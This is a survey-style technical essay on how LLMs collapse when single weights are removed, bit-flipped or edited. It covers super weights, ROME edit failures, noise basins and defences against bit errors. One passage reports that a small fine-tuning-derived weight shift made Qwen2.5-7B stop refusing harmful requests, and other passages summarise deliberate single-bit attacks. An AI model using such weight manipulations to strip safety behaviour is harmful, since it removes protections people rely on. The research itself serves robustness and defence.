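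To find a super weight, Yu and colleagues ran one prompt through the model and recorded the largest value entering and leaving the down-projection in each layer. In Llama-7B, both values spiked in layer 2. The input spike was at index 7003 and the output spike at index 3968, so the super weight is in row 3968, column 7003 of that layer's down-projection. They then zeroed the weight and repeated the search until the remaining spikes were much smaller. The method needs no test data and avoids trying billions of weights one by one.

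Other researchers call this output spike a massive activation, meaning a single value at least about a thousand times the median. Once it enters the residual stream, it stays there through most of the remaining layers.

| Model | Super weights | Layers | Output positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 1 | 2 | 3968 |
| Llama-13B | 2 | 2 | 2231 |
| Llama-30B | 3 | 3, 10 | 5633 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 1 | 2533 |
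| Llama-2-13B | 1 | 3 | 4743 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 1 | 2070 |
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 1 | 1764 |
| OLMo-7B | 4 | 1, 2, 7, 24 | 269 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 2, 4 | 525, 1113, 1693 |

Within each model here except Phi-3-mini, all the super weights write to the same position. Most are in early layers, though one of OLMo-7B's is in layer 24 of 32, which doesn't fit the paper's statement that they always occur early. The instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B have their super weights at the same coordinates as the original models, so further training doesn't seem to move them.

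The super weights in Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B write to positions 2533 and 4743, respectively. In each model, that position is also one of the two that stood out in the Fudan experiments. The Fudan group found these positions using gradients during training on six languages, and Yu and colleagues found them using activations on a single prompt, so the agreement is good evidence that the positions are special.

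### The damage to Llama-7B

Yu and colleagues compared four versions of Llama-7B. One was intact, one was missing its super weight, and one was missing the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger than the super weight. In the fourth, they set the super weight to zero but manually restored the massive activation at the layer where it normally first appears.

| Test | Intact | Super weight zeroed | 7,000 others zeroed | Super weight zeroed, activation restored |
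|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity | 5.67 | 1,211 | 6.08 | 721 |
| C4 perplexity (web text) | 7.08 | 764 | 7.57 | 476 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 73.5 | 0.5 | 69.9 | 12.8 |
| SciQ (science) | 94.6 | 39.4 | 94.4 | 61.7 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 75.3 | 39.6 | 74.8 | 54.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 41.8 | 19.8 | 41.5 | 26.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 78.7 | 59.9 | 78.5 | 68.0 |
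| HellaSwag (sentence endings) | 56.9 | 30.7 | 56.4 | 56.9 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 70.0 | 56.1 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| Average accuracy | 70.1 | 35.1 | 69.2 | 50.1 |

Removing its super weight makes Llama-7B collapse. Perplexity on WikiText rises about 210-fold, which is closer to two orders of magnitude than the three stated in the paper's abstract. Average accuracy falls to 35.1%, compared with about 29% for guessing. The model still does somewhat better than chance on a few multiple-choice tests, but it is almost always wrong on LAMBADA, where it has to produce the word itself. Removing the 7,000 other weights lowers average accuracy by about one point.

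Across 500 LAMBADA prompts, removing the weight roughly doubled the average probability of "the", raised that of a full stop about fivefold, and raised that of a comma about tenfold. Words that carry more meaning became less likely. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at only 9.0%. The damaged model still predicts common English tokens, but it seems to make little use of the preceding text.

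Enlarging a super weight doesn't cause this kind of harm. Yu and colleagues multiplied it by factors of up to 3 and found that some enlargement slightly improved average accuracy, from 70.12% to 70.51% in Llama-7B and by 0.1 points or less in three other models. They picked the factor that scored best on the same tests, so gains this small could easily be due to chance. Still, the finding means that the exact value of a super weight isn't critical.

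Super weights also help explain why the pruning methods described earlier work. Wanda takes the size of a weight's input into account, so a super weight should be among the last weights it removes. Yu and colleagues found that two older methods of quantization, which means storing weights with fewer bits, also protect super weights. AWQ enlarges Llama-7B's super weight twelvefold before rounding, which makes the rounding error relatively smaller. SqueezeLLM stores a small share of outlier weights at higher precision, and that share always included the super weights.

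### How much the restored activation recovers

Yu and colleagues report that, after they removed a super weight, restoring the massive activation it normally creates recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. They conclude that the activation explains only part of the super weight's importance. The super weight also affects the same output position for every other token, and the experiment didn't restore those smaller contributions.

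The 42% recovery figure is doubtful. The restored model's scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande match the intact model's to the second decimal place (56.93 and 70.01), although every other score is still far below normal. A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence. Without those two tests, the recovery is about 31%.

The recovery looks much smaller still when measured by the loss. On WikiText, the loss is 1.74 for the intact model, 7.10 without the super weight and 6.58 with the activation restored, so restoring the activation undid only about 10% of the increase. The figure is about the same for C4. The restored model still counts as collapsed by the perplexity standard, even though it gets half of the test questions right.

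### Five rows in Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters

The largest model that Yu and colleagues listed has about 30 billion parameters. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) tested models more than ten times larger in *House of Cards*, though they removed more than one weight. They changed the two matrices that compute the down-projection's inputs $X_{ik}$, rather than the down-projection itself. Each row of those matrices helps produce one input. The team fed the model the special start-of-text token, found the largest of these inputs in one early layer, and called the rows that produced them "massive weights".

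In Llama-3-8B, the top five rows of the two matrices hold 40,960 weights, or 0.0005% of the model. In Llama-3.1-405B, they make up about 0.00004%. Oh and colleagues zeroed those five rows in one experiment and all the remaining rows of the same two matrices in another.

| Model | Measure | Intact | Five rows zeroed | Only those five kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | WikiText perplexity | 5.75 | 105 | 10.2 |
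| Llama-3-8B | Accuracy, five tests | 73.0 | 39.4 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | WikiText perplexity | 2.68 | 11,136 | 3.47 |
| Llama-3-70B | Accuracy, five tests | 80.1 | 38.9 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | WikiText perplexity | 1.41 | 1,786 | 2.47 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Accuracy, five tests | 81.3 | 38.1 | 76.4 |

Guessing would score about 40% on these tests, so all three models fall to chance without the five rows. Larger size does not protect the models here, since perplexity rises more than a thousandfold in the two larger ones, compared with about 18-fold in the 8B model.

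Keeping only the five rows does little harm, even though Llama-3-8B has 14,336 rows in each of these matrices. In models of up to 13 billion parameters, keeping a single row was nearly enough. Models of 70 billion or more needed about 30 rows, which is consistent with the large drop in the 70B model's accuracy. Oh and colleagues infer that pre-training concentrates on the massive weights, but the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the model needs little from this layer's feed-forward block besides the spike. This may help explain why, in the layer-removal studies, removing groups of layers near the start usually did the most harm.

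The two papers almost certainly describe the same mechanism. The top-ranked rows in Oh and colleagues' list are 7890 for Llama-2-7B, 7678 for Llama-2-13B, 7310 for Mistral-7B and 808 for Phi-3-mini, which match the columns of the super weights in Yu and colleagues' list. The super weight is a large number that multiplies a large input from the row, so zeroing either the row or the super weight removes their product.

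### Models that resist

Not every model broke. Oh and colleagues increased the number of zeroed rows and found clear differences between families:

- The Llama-2 and Llama-3 models dropped sharply after losing as few as three rows, whatever their size. Mistral-7B was badly damaged after losing five.
- Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, declined considerably when the team zeroed 50 rows in the relevant expert, but it didn't break down completely.
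- Phi-3-mini was vulnerable, but Phi-3-medium, with 14 billion parameters, resisted.
- The Gemma-2 models lost almost nothing. Even zeroing both matrices in the chosen layer had no noticeable effect.

Gemma-2 differs in that it normalizes the output of each block before adding it to the residual stream, which limits how large a spike any one block can add. Its internal values grow and shrink gradually over the layers.

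Phi-3-medium is harder to explain. Oh and colleagues point out that the Phi-3 models use dropout, which randomly zeroes some values during training, on the output of each block. They suggest that dropout combined with longer training (4.8 trillion tokens, compared with 3.3 trillion for Phi-3-mini) might have kept Phi-3-medium from relying on a few weights. But the two models also differ in size, and nobody has trained versions that differ in only one of these respects. It's also possible that Phi-3-medium depends on spikes from more than one layer, in which case removing rows from a single layer wouldn't expose the weakness.

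### A few experts in mixture-of-experts models

The strongest evidence from models released in 2025 concerns mixture-of-experts designs. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the experts that create massive activations. To count as a "super expert", an expert must be in a layer where massive activations form, and its largest down-projection output must be in the top 0.5% for the whole model and more than a tenth of the overall maximum. The team then disabled these experts by skipping them whenever the router picked them.

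| Model | Experts skipped | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Test average before | Test average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 3.84 | 6.23 | 67.8 | 49.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 6.31 | 10.75 | 60.3 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, direct answers | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 | 59.86 | 70.2 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning mode | 3 of 6,144 | 8.70 | 59.86 | 69.4 | 4.0 |
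| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 3.33 | 5.18 | 75.6 | 1.8 |

Skipping the same number of random experts changed the averages by less than half a point, even when they came from the same layers. Deliberate pruning with OMP-MoE also caused only a modest loss, although it removed about 3,000 of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts.

An expert contains millions of weights, so these removals are much bigger than removing one super weight, but they raise perplexity less. DeepSeek-R1's perplexity rose by only 56%, while its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 97.6% to 4.0%, and it solved none of the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions. Su and colleagues read the models' answers to the MATH-500 problems and found that nearly all repeated themselves until they hit the length limit.

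A perplexity test supplies the correct preceding text at every step, so one bad prediction doesn't affect the next. When a model writes a long solution, each prediction builds on the model's own earlier output, including its mistakes. That is probably why a model can fail completely at reasoning tasks when its perplexity has risen only moderately. Perplexity alone can therefore badly understate the damage to a reasoning model.

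The two studies of Mixtral agree well. Oh and colleagues traced its spike to expert 4 in layer 2, counting from one. Su and colleagues found a single super expert at layer 1, expert 3, counting from zero, which is the same expert. Both teams found serious degradation but not collapse.

Studies disagree more about attention sinks, which are tokens, usually the first in the text, that receive much of the attention whatever their meaning. When Su and colleagues skipped Qwen3-30B-A3B's three super experts, the attention going to the first token fell by about 90%. Yu and colleagues found that attention sinks persisted after they removed super weights, though the models no longer worked properly. The results may differ because the removals were not equally thorough. Skipping the three experts eliminated Qwen's massive activations entirely, while zeroing Llama-7B's super weight shrank the massive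 activation by 75%, and what remained may have been enough to maintain the sink. Yu and colleagues' result still means that a model can collapse without losing its attention sinks.

### A replication with five null results

A July 2026 replication by researchers at Amazon Web Services seems to limit the claim. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag zeroed a few weights in each of ten models. For five models, they used coordinates they credit to Yu and colleagues. For the other five, they zeroed the two largest down-projection weights they could find.

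| Model | How they chose the weights | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | ARC-Easy before | ARC-Easy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Published coordinates | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6 | 27.0 |
| OLMo-7B | Published coordinates | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3 | 60.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | Published coordinates | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9 | 34.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Published coordinates | 8.08 | Infinite | 80.3 | 25.6 |
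| Llama-3-8B | Published coordinates | 7.44 | Infinite | 80.8 | 25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Largest weights | 8.92 | 8.92 | 82.3 | 82.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Largest weights | 9.51 | 9.51 | 74.5 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Largest weights | 11.96 | 11.96 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Largest weights | 12.21 | 12.21 | 76.8 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Largest weights | 24.08 | 24.04 | 85.9 | 85.8 |

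The upper half of the table is a strong replication, in which removing between one and six weights is enough to collapse each of the five models. The directory in Yu and colleagues' paper has no entry for Llama-3-8B, so it isn't clear where that model's three coordinates came from. OLMo-7B is the exception, because its perplexity rises more than 4,000-fold but it still answers 60.5% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly. Subramanian and colleagues explain that picking the most probable of four answers is much easier than producing text. They also zeroed only two of the four super weights listed for that model. DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern, with its answers becoming useless although its perplexity hardly rose.

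The lower half is the basis for the paper's statement that the phenomenon "does not universally apply to all LLMs". But it doesn't show that those five models have no super weights, because the method was unlikely to find them. A super weight matters because it multiplies an enormous input, and a weight's size doesn't indicate how large its input is. In the worked example above, the largest weight contributed 0.9 to an output of about 300. Yu and colleagues had already found that zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights hardly affects Llama-7B, which does have a super weight. We would therefore expect zeroing two large weights to have no visible effect whether or not a model has a super weight.

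Subramanian and colleagues partly recognize this, writing that high magnitude isn't sufficient to identify super weights and that the activation method may find positions that the magnitude method misses. Removing Qwen2.5-1.5B's largest weights did nothing, even though they are about 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B. As a useful control, the team could have checked whether the magnitude method finds the known super weight in Mistral-7B. Better still, they could have run one prompt through each of the five models and zeroed the weight behind the biggest activation spike, which takes minutes.

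Evidence from Oh and colleagues suggests that the five null results don't all have the same cause. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-405B both fell to chance in their experiments, so it would be surprising if Llama-3.1-8B were immune. Gemma-2-9B probably has no super weight, since it did well even without two whole matrices in the layer with the largest spike. So there are exceptions, but the evidence for them comes from Gemma-2 and Phi-3-medium in the 2024 study, and the 2026 null results add little.

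Yu and colleagues located super weights with a single prompt, so other prompts might have pointed to other weights. In their replication, Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through OLMo-1B. Nine weights were behind the largest spikes in every passage, and only 58 were behind them in at least one. The location of the spikes therefore hardly depends on the text. The team didn't zero the nine weights separately, so some of them may be harmless to remove.

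### Training the critical weights, or training without them

If a few weights matter so much, adjusting only those might teach a model a new task with little compute. Subramanian and colleagues tried this on OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, using about 2,250 ARC-Easy questions and keeping every other weight fixed.

| Weights trained | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 73.3 |
| 100 super weights | 25.3 | 26.3 |
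| 4,096 super weights | 26.3 | 26.1 |
| 4,096 super weights and their neighbours (36,864 in all) | 25.6 | 26.1 |
| 4,096 random weights in the down-projections | 64.2 | – |
| LoRA on the attention matrices | 66.9 | 77.3 |

Random guessing scores about 25% on these questions, so training only the critical weights wiped out the models' ability to answer them. Training an equal number of random weights in the same matrices improved OLMo-1B slightly. So did LoRA, a standard method that keeps the original weights fixed, trains two thin matrices for each large one, and adds their product to it. The authors conclude that a weight can be important without being useful to train by itself.

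That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment provides less evidence about super weights than its labels suggest. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights in OLMo-1B and four in OLMo-7B, so nearly all of the 100 to 8,192 weights trained here must be something else. The paper is also inconsistent about how the team chose them. Its method description specifies the largest weights, but its discussion of limitations refers to Yu and colleagues' coordinates. The team ran the random control only once. They suggest that large weights, activations and gradients amplify one another until training diverges. A lower learning rate might prevent that, but they report only one rate.

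It is also not obvious that changes to the true super weights caused the failure. Training changed the selected weights by about 8% on average, and Yu and colleagues found that models tolerate an enlarged super weight quite well. Uncoordinated changes to hundreds of other large weights seem at least as likely a cause.

Oh and colleagues instead trained models to work without the critical weights. Their method, MacDrop, randomly zeroes entries in the five massive rows during fine-tuning. It zeroes 80% of the entries at first and gradually reduces the share to zero, so the finished model has its original rows back. They combined MacDrop with LoRA and its variant DoRA, then zeroed the top three rows to test how much the models still depended on them.

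| Model and method | Accuracy after losing three rows, ordinary fine-tuning | With MacDrop |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, LoRA | 40.4 | 47.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, DoRA | 40.3 | 72.7 |
| Mistral-7B, LoRA | 55.9 | 67.2 |
| Mistral-7B, DoRA | 56.4 | 73.3 |

After only 579 training steps with DoRA and MacDrop, Llama-3-8B scored 76.4% intact and 72.7% without the three rows. As with BERT, a short period of further training lets the rest of the model take over most of what the missing weights did, at least on these multiple-choice tests. The LoRA result for the same model is much weaker, for no obvious reason. Oh and colleagues did not report the perplexity of the damaged models, so it is unclear whether they could still write coherent text.

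## Collapse from bit errors, single edits and noise in the weights

Zeroing a weight changes it by no more than its own size, but a memory fault can change it by far more. Computers store each weight as a string of bits, and ageing hardware or a stray high-energy particle occasionally flips one of them. Many models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has one sign bit $s$, eight exponent bits that encode a whole number $e$, and seven fraction bits that encode a fraction $m$ between 0 and 1:

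$$x = (-1)^s \times 2^{e-127} \times (1+m)$$

For a weight of 0.5, $e$ is 126 and $m$ is 0. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) points out that flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to $e$ and turns 0.5 into $2^{127}$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Flipping the lowest fraction bit turns 0.5 into 0.504, and no single fraction bit can change a weight by more than half its size. Every weight between −2 and 2 has a zero in its top exponent bit, so flipping that bit makes most weights enormous.

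Quantized models often store weights in INT8, as whole numbers from −128 to 127 multiplied by a scale that many weights share. INT8 has no exponent bits, so flipping a weight's top bit changes the weight by 128 times the scale, which is about the size of the largest weight that shares the scale.

### Random bit errors

Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in the weights and intermediate values of two Llama models and of ResNet-50, an older image classifier. They ran 100 trials at each error rate, and each rate was ten times the previous one. The last column below is a rough calculation based on each model's size.

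| Model | Weights | Error rate at which most or all trials failed | Flipped weight bits at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 1 in 10 million | 40 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 billion | 1 in a billion | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 1 in a billion | 130 |

The paper concludes that language models fail at error rates roughly 100 to 1,000 times lower than the image classifier, possibly because attention and the residual stream spread a corrupted value. But most of the gap seems to come from size. A larger model has more bits to corrupt, and all three models failed after somewhere between a few tens and a little over a hundred weight bits had flipped. One bit in 16 is a top exponent bit, so at these rates between one and eight weights in each model would have become extremely large.

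Hardware corrects most, but not all, memory errors before they reach the model. Ko and colleagues cite Meta's report that uncorrectable memory errors interrupted the training of its largest Llama 3 model 72 times in 54 days on 16,384 graphics processors.

In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested INT8 models, in which no single error can be astronomically large. They flipped each weight bit with a probability of 0.0003, or roughly 200,000 bits per trial in OPT-125M, a small language model. Most of the 500 trials left perplexity near its normal value of 25, but 26 of them (5.2%) pushed it past 100, the paper's threshold for failure, and the worst reached 6,442. They then replayed the errors from some of the failed trials one at a time and found that a single bit could reproduce the failure, with one such bit raising perplexity to 2,480.

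They also ran 1,000 trials on each of four larger models:

| Model | Bits flipped per trial | Trials with perplexity above 100 | Worst perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.9 million | 0.2% | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 0.1% | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 0.1% | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 3.4% | 32,500 |

These models nearly always survive millions of random errors, but occasionally one fails. If a single critical bit caused each failure, the failure rates would imply about 180 such bits in OPT-125M, about 115 in Qwen2.5-7B and only a handful in Llama-2-7B. The last estimate is very uncertain because a failure rate of 0.1% is one trial in 1,000. Flipping a single bit can do more damage than anything in the table. Liu and Chen verified one flip that raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity from 6.13 to 428,000, and another that raised Llama-2-7B's from 5.18 to 21,800.

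As with super weights, the damage depends on the size of the input that the weight multiplies. In OPT-125M, that input was about 6, while neighbouring inputs were mostly between −0.2 and 0.2. In all three models, the verified faults affected weights that multiply the largest or second-largest input to their layer. Unlike a super weight, which causes damage when it is removed, such a weight may have been unimportant until the error made it too large.

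The effect of an error also depends on when it occurs, at least for temporary faults. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected faults into three language models on 13 tasks. The models were more vulnerable while reading the prompt and producing the first token than later. Layers that expand a vector dampened errors, while layers that shrink it amplified them.

### A single bit within the normal range

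A flipped bit can ruin a model without producing an absurd value, so an operator who checks for weights like $10^{38}$ will not catch every harmful error. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, tested seven Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and counted only errors that left the altered weight between the smallest and largest weights already in its layer. In bfloat16, flipping one bit lowered each model's accuracy to zero on both MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge, and SST-2. The intact models had scored 53% to 77% on MMLU and 83% to 96% on SST-2.

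Guessing would score 25% on MMLU and 50% on SST-2, so a score of zero suggests that the models had stopped giving usable answers, not just lost their knowledge. Guo and colleagues used only 100 examples per evaluation, but that is enough to detect a drop this large. In each bfloat16 model, they found between 8 and 53 bits that could each push MMLU accuracy below chance.

The INT8 models were somewhat harder to break when errors could affect only the quantized weights. One bit error was still enough in most cases, but Gemma3-12B needed five on MMLU, and it still scored 43% on SST-2 after seven. Quantization usually leaves biases and normalization parameters in floating point. When errors could affect those too, a single one brought Gemma3-12B to zero on both tests. Removing two whole matrices had barely affected its predecessor, Gemma-2, so a model family can apparently tolerate removals without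 tolerating altered values.

### Defences against bit errors

The checksums that Kovaleva and colleagues recommended for BERT would detect any of these changes in a stored file, but continually checking billions of weights while a model runs takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues suggest checking only the layers that don't expand the vector. They also suggest generating the first token twice and comparing the results before continuing.

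Ko and colleagues propose RangeGuard, which protects the approximate size of each number instead of its exact bits. It divides the possible values into intervals and stores error-correcting information about which interval each value belongs to. If an error moves a value into another interval, the memory controller substitutes a typical value from the original interval. This requires much less stored information than restoring the exact number would. RangeGuard uses only the 2 bytes per 32 that graphics memory already reserves for error correction. Without protection, Llama-3.2-1B usually fails when one bit in a billion is corrupted, but with RangeGuard it kept working at one in a million.

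Liu and Chen instead remove the large inputs that make some errors so harmful. They multiply each layer's input $X$ by a rotation matrix $Q$ and apply the reverse rotation to the weights $W$:

$$XW = (XQ)(Q^\top W)$$

The rotation spreads each large input over many positions without changing the layer's output, apart from rounding. For example, if it spreads an input of 6 evenly over 512 positions, each receives about 0.27, so an error in any one weight is multiplied by about 0.27 rather than by as much as 6.

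With the rotation, none of the four larger models failed in 1,000 trials, and Qwen2.5-7B's worst perplexity fell from 32,500 to 8.43. An older rotation method called QuaRot, designed to improve quantization, did equally well against random errors. When the bit flips were chosen deliberately, the eight unprotected models that Liu and Chen tested exceeded a perplexity of 100 after 2 to 18 flips. With their rotation, six of the eight stayed below that perplexity after 100 flips. The rotation made processing a prompt take 5% to 14% longer.

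The rotation doesn't protect embeddings, quantization scales or normalization parameters. This gap is serious because resetting a single RMSNorm scaling factor collapsed LLaMA-2-13B.

### Collapse after editing one fact

Model editing tries to change a single fact in a trained model without retraining it. One well-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the down-projection of one feed-forward block as a lookup table. The vector that enters the matrix at the subject of a sentence, such as "the United States", is the key $k$. To change the president's name, ROME computes an output $v_*$ that would lead the model to the new name, and then updates the matrix $W$:

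$$W \leftarrow W + \frac{(v_* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

The matrix $C$ summarizes the keys of many other pieces of text, and its inverse reduces the update's effect on them. After the update, $W$ maps $k$ to exactly $v_*$. The denominator is a single number, so if it is close to zero, the update becomes very large.

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to insert each of 21,919 invented facts into a fresh copy of the model. A single edit raised perplexity above 1,000 in 77 cases for GPT-2-XL, 85 for GPT-J and 21 for Llama-2-7B. The table gives the worst case for each model. PIQA is a two-choice test, so guessing scores 50%.

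| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | LAMBADA before | LAMBADA after | PIQA before | PIQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 68 | 179,838 | 44.6 | 0 | 70.8 | 52.7 |
| GPT-J | 50 | 184,391 | 61.4 | 0 | 75.4 | 51.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 37 | 7,751 | 68.1 | 0.1 | 78.5 | 50.9 |

Fewer than 0.4% of the edits cause these complete collapses, which is probably why earlier evaluations missed them. The usual check for side effects is to ask the edited model a few unrelated questions. One edit to GPT-2-XL, which changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft, passed that check perfectly but raised the model's perplexity to 6,275.

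The same group found the cause a few months later. In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared the harmful edits with 1,000 normal ones. In GPT-2-XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for normal edits and 0.04 for harmful ones, while the numerator only about doubled. By these averages, a harmful update is roughly 500 times larger than a normal one.

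The small denominator came from an inconsistency in ROME's published code. To make edits work in varied contexts, the code averaged the key over several texts in which random words precede the subject. But at one place in the denominator, it used the key of the subject alone. The two keys are normally similar, but they differ greatly when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, because GPT-2-XL and GPT-J process the first token of any text very differently from the rest. Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral put a special start-of-text token before every input, so the subject never comes first. When the team removed that token, those models collapsed too.

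In Llama-2-7B's 21 harmful edits, the subjects instead end with a full stop, as in "Clint Murchison, Jr.", a pattern the paper does not explain. The same mismatch would arise if the model treats the first full stop in a text specially, as it does the first token, because the random words placed before the subject often contain full stops.

*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reproduced the main pattern, in which an edit causes collapse when its subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. An edit that placed China in Antarctica raised a model's perplexity 50-fold; "China" is one token and opened the prompt. Changing the answer to "The capital of Germany is" to "Paris" did not cause such damage, because "Germany" comes later in the sentence. Nor did an edit whose prompt began with "Sri Lanka", which is more than one token.

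Using the averaged key throughout prevents this collapse. It reduced the worst perplexity after the harmful edits from 26,085 to 70.7 in GPT-2-XL, and from 10,575 to 33.2 in Llama-2-7B. (The follow-up paper's worst cases for the original code differ from those in the first paper, but the model clearly collapsed in all of them.) However, only 5% of the corrected edits worked in GPT-2-XL, because the subject was still the first token in the test prompt. Adding random text before the prompt raised the success rate to 100%, but the model produced the new fact for only 17% of reworded prompts.

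*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) independently fixed the method so it could be used for many edits in a row, although performance still declined as edits accumulated. In earlier tests of the original ROME code by Yang and colleagues, 107 ordinary edits left Llama-2-7B's perplexity almost unchanged at 37.5, while 107 edits from the harmful set raised it to $1.19 \times 10^{11}$.

Collapse after a ROME edit is weaker evidence of fragility than collapse after a bit error. The edit is meant to change only one fact, but it can alter millions of weights in one matrix, and the harmful edits altered them by far too much. The more informative finding is that a formula that works for almost every other token fails on the first one, because that token's internal vector is so unusual.

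### Random noise in every weight

Random noise changes every weight a little. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, drew a random number from a standard normal distribution for each weight, multiplied it by a noise level $\alpha$ and added it to the weight. Qwen2.5-7B's score on a coding test changed as follows:

| Noise level $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
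|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

As noise in the weights increases, performance stays almost flat at first and then drops to zero, a shape the paper calls a basin. Different random draws of the noise gave nearly identical curves. Larger models had wider basins. Qwen2.5-32B tolerated nearly twice as much noise as the 7B model, and the 0.5B model hardly had a basin.

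The flat floor depends partly on how the researchers measured performance. They scored each answer as right or wrong, and a right answer stays right until another answer becomes more probable. When they used a test based on probabilities, the curve was smooth. Chen and colleagues argue that scoring doesn't fully explain the floor, because the noisy models often reworded their solutions and still reached the correct answer.

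Longer training can make models more sensitive to noise. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in the models that had trained on more tokens. At first the improvement from extra training outweighed the added sensitivity, but beyond some point more training made the noisy models worse.

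A similar effect appeared in OLMo-1B, a public model. After instruction tuning, it scored up to 3% lower on one test when pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion. The effect was not observed in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

Chen and colleagues found the opposite trend in a 127-million-parameter model, whose basin widened throughout training. Both results may be right, because they cover different stages of training. Chen and colleagues' model was trained on about 160 tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues trained their main 30-million-parameter models on between about 130 and 4,300, so most of their evidence comes from much longer training relative to model size. OLMo-1B's decline began at more than 2,000 tokens per parameter, while the 7B models had been trained on only about 430. All of these results would fit a basin that widens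 early in training and narrows much later, but the two groups scaled their noise differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Flat in most directions, steep in a few

A model can tolerate noise in all its weights and still collapse when one weight changes, because the two changes point in different directions. We can treat the weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Any change to the model is then a step $\delta$ in that space. Near a well-trained model, the slope of the loss is small, and for small steps the loss rises by approximately

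$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A step of length $r$ in the steepest direction raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2} r^2 \lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature. A step of the same length in a random direction raises it, on average, by $\tfrac{1}{2} r^2$ times the mean curvature. In a model with 7 billion weights, one extremely steep direction adds only a seven-billionth of its curvature to that mean.

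The distances in Chen and colleagues' experiment make this concrete. At a noise level of 0.003, Qwen2.5-7B moves a total distance of about 251, but each weight typically changes by only about 0.003. Zeroing a single weight of size 1 moves a model a distance of just 1, yet it changes that weight more than 300 times as much as the noise does. The noise reaches every critical weight, but too weakly to matter. (The formula holds only for small steps, so it can't predict the damage from a large change to one weight.)

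This also explains why random bit errors and random noise cause such different failures. Noise changes all the weights by similar amounts, so results vary little between trials. Bit errors change fewer weights, some of them severely, so the model looks fine in most trials but collapses in the few where a critical weight is among those changed.

Chen and colleagues also searched for the most harmful direction, using steps of the same total length as the noise. All the abilities they tested disappeared at the smallest step they tried. Some other directions quickly damage only one ability. When they moved Qwen2.5-7B in the direction produced by ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful requests, it quickly stopped refusing them, but its mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up.

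A model can leave the basin and still work. The weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B are about 1,821 away from those of Qwen2.5-7B, roughly seven times the noise step of 251, but the model works well because training determined the direction of the change.

Tolerance to noise does put a mathematical limit on the worst case, though a weak one. Let $S$ be a model's average score, between 0 and 1, when noise of level $\sigma$ is added to its weights. After any change of length $r$, the new average score $S'$ under the same noise satisfies

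$$S' \geq \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

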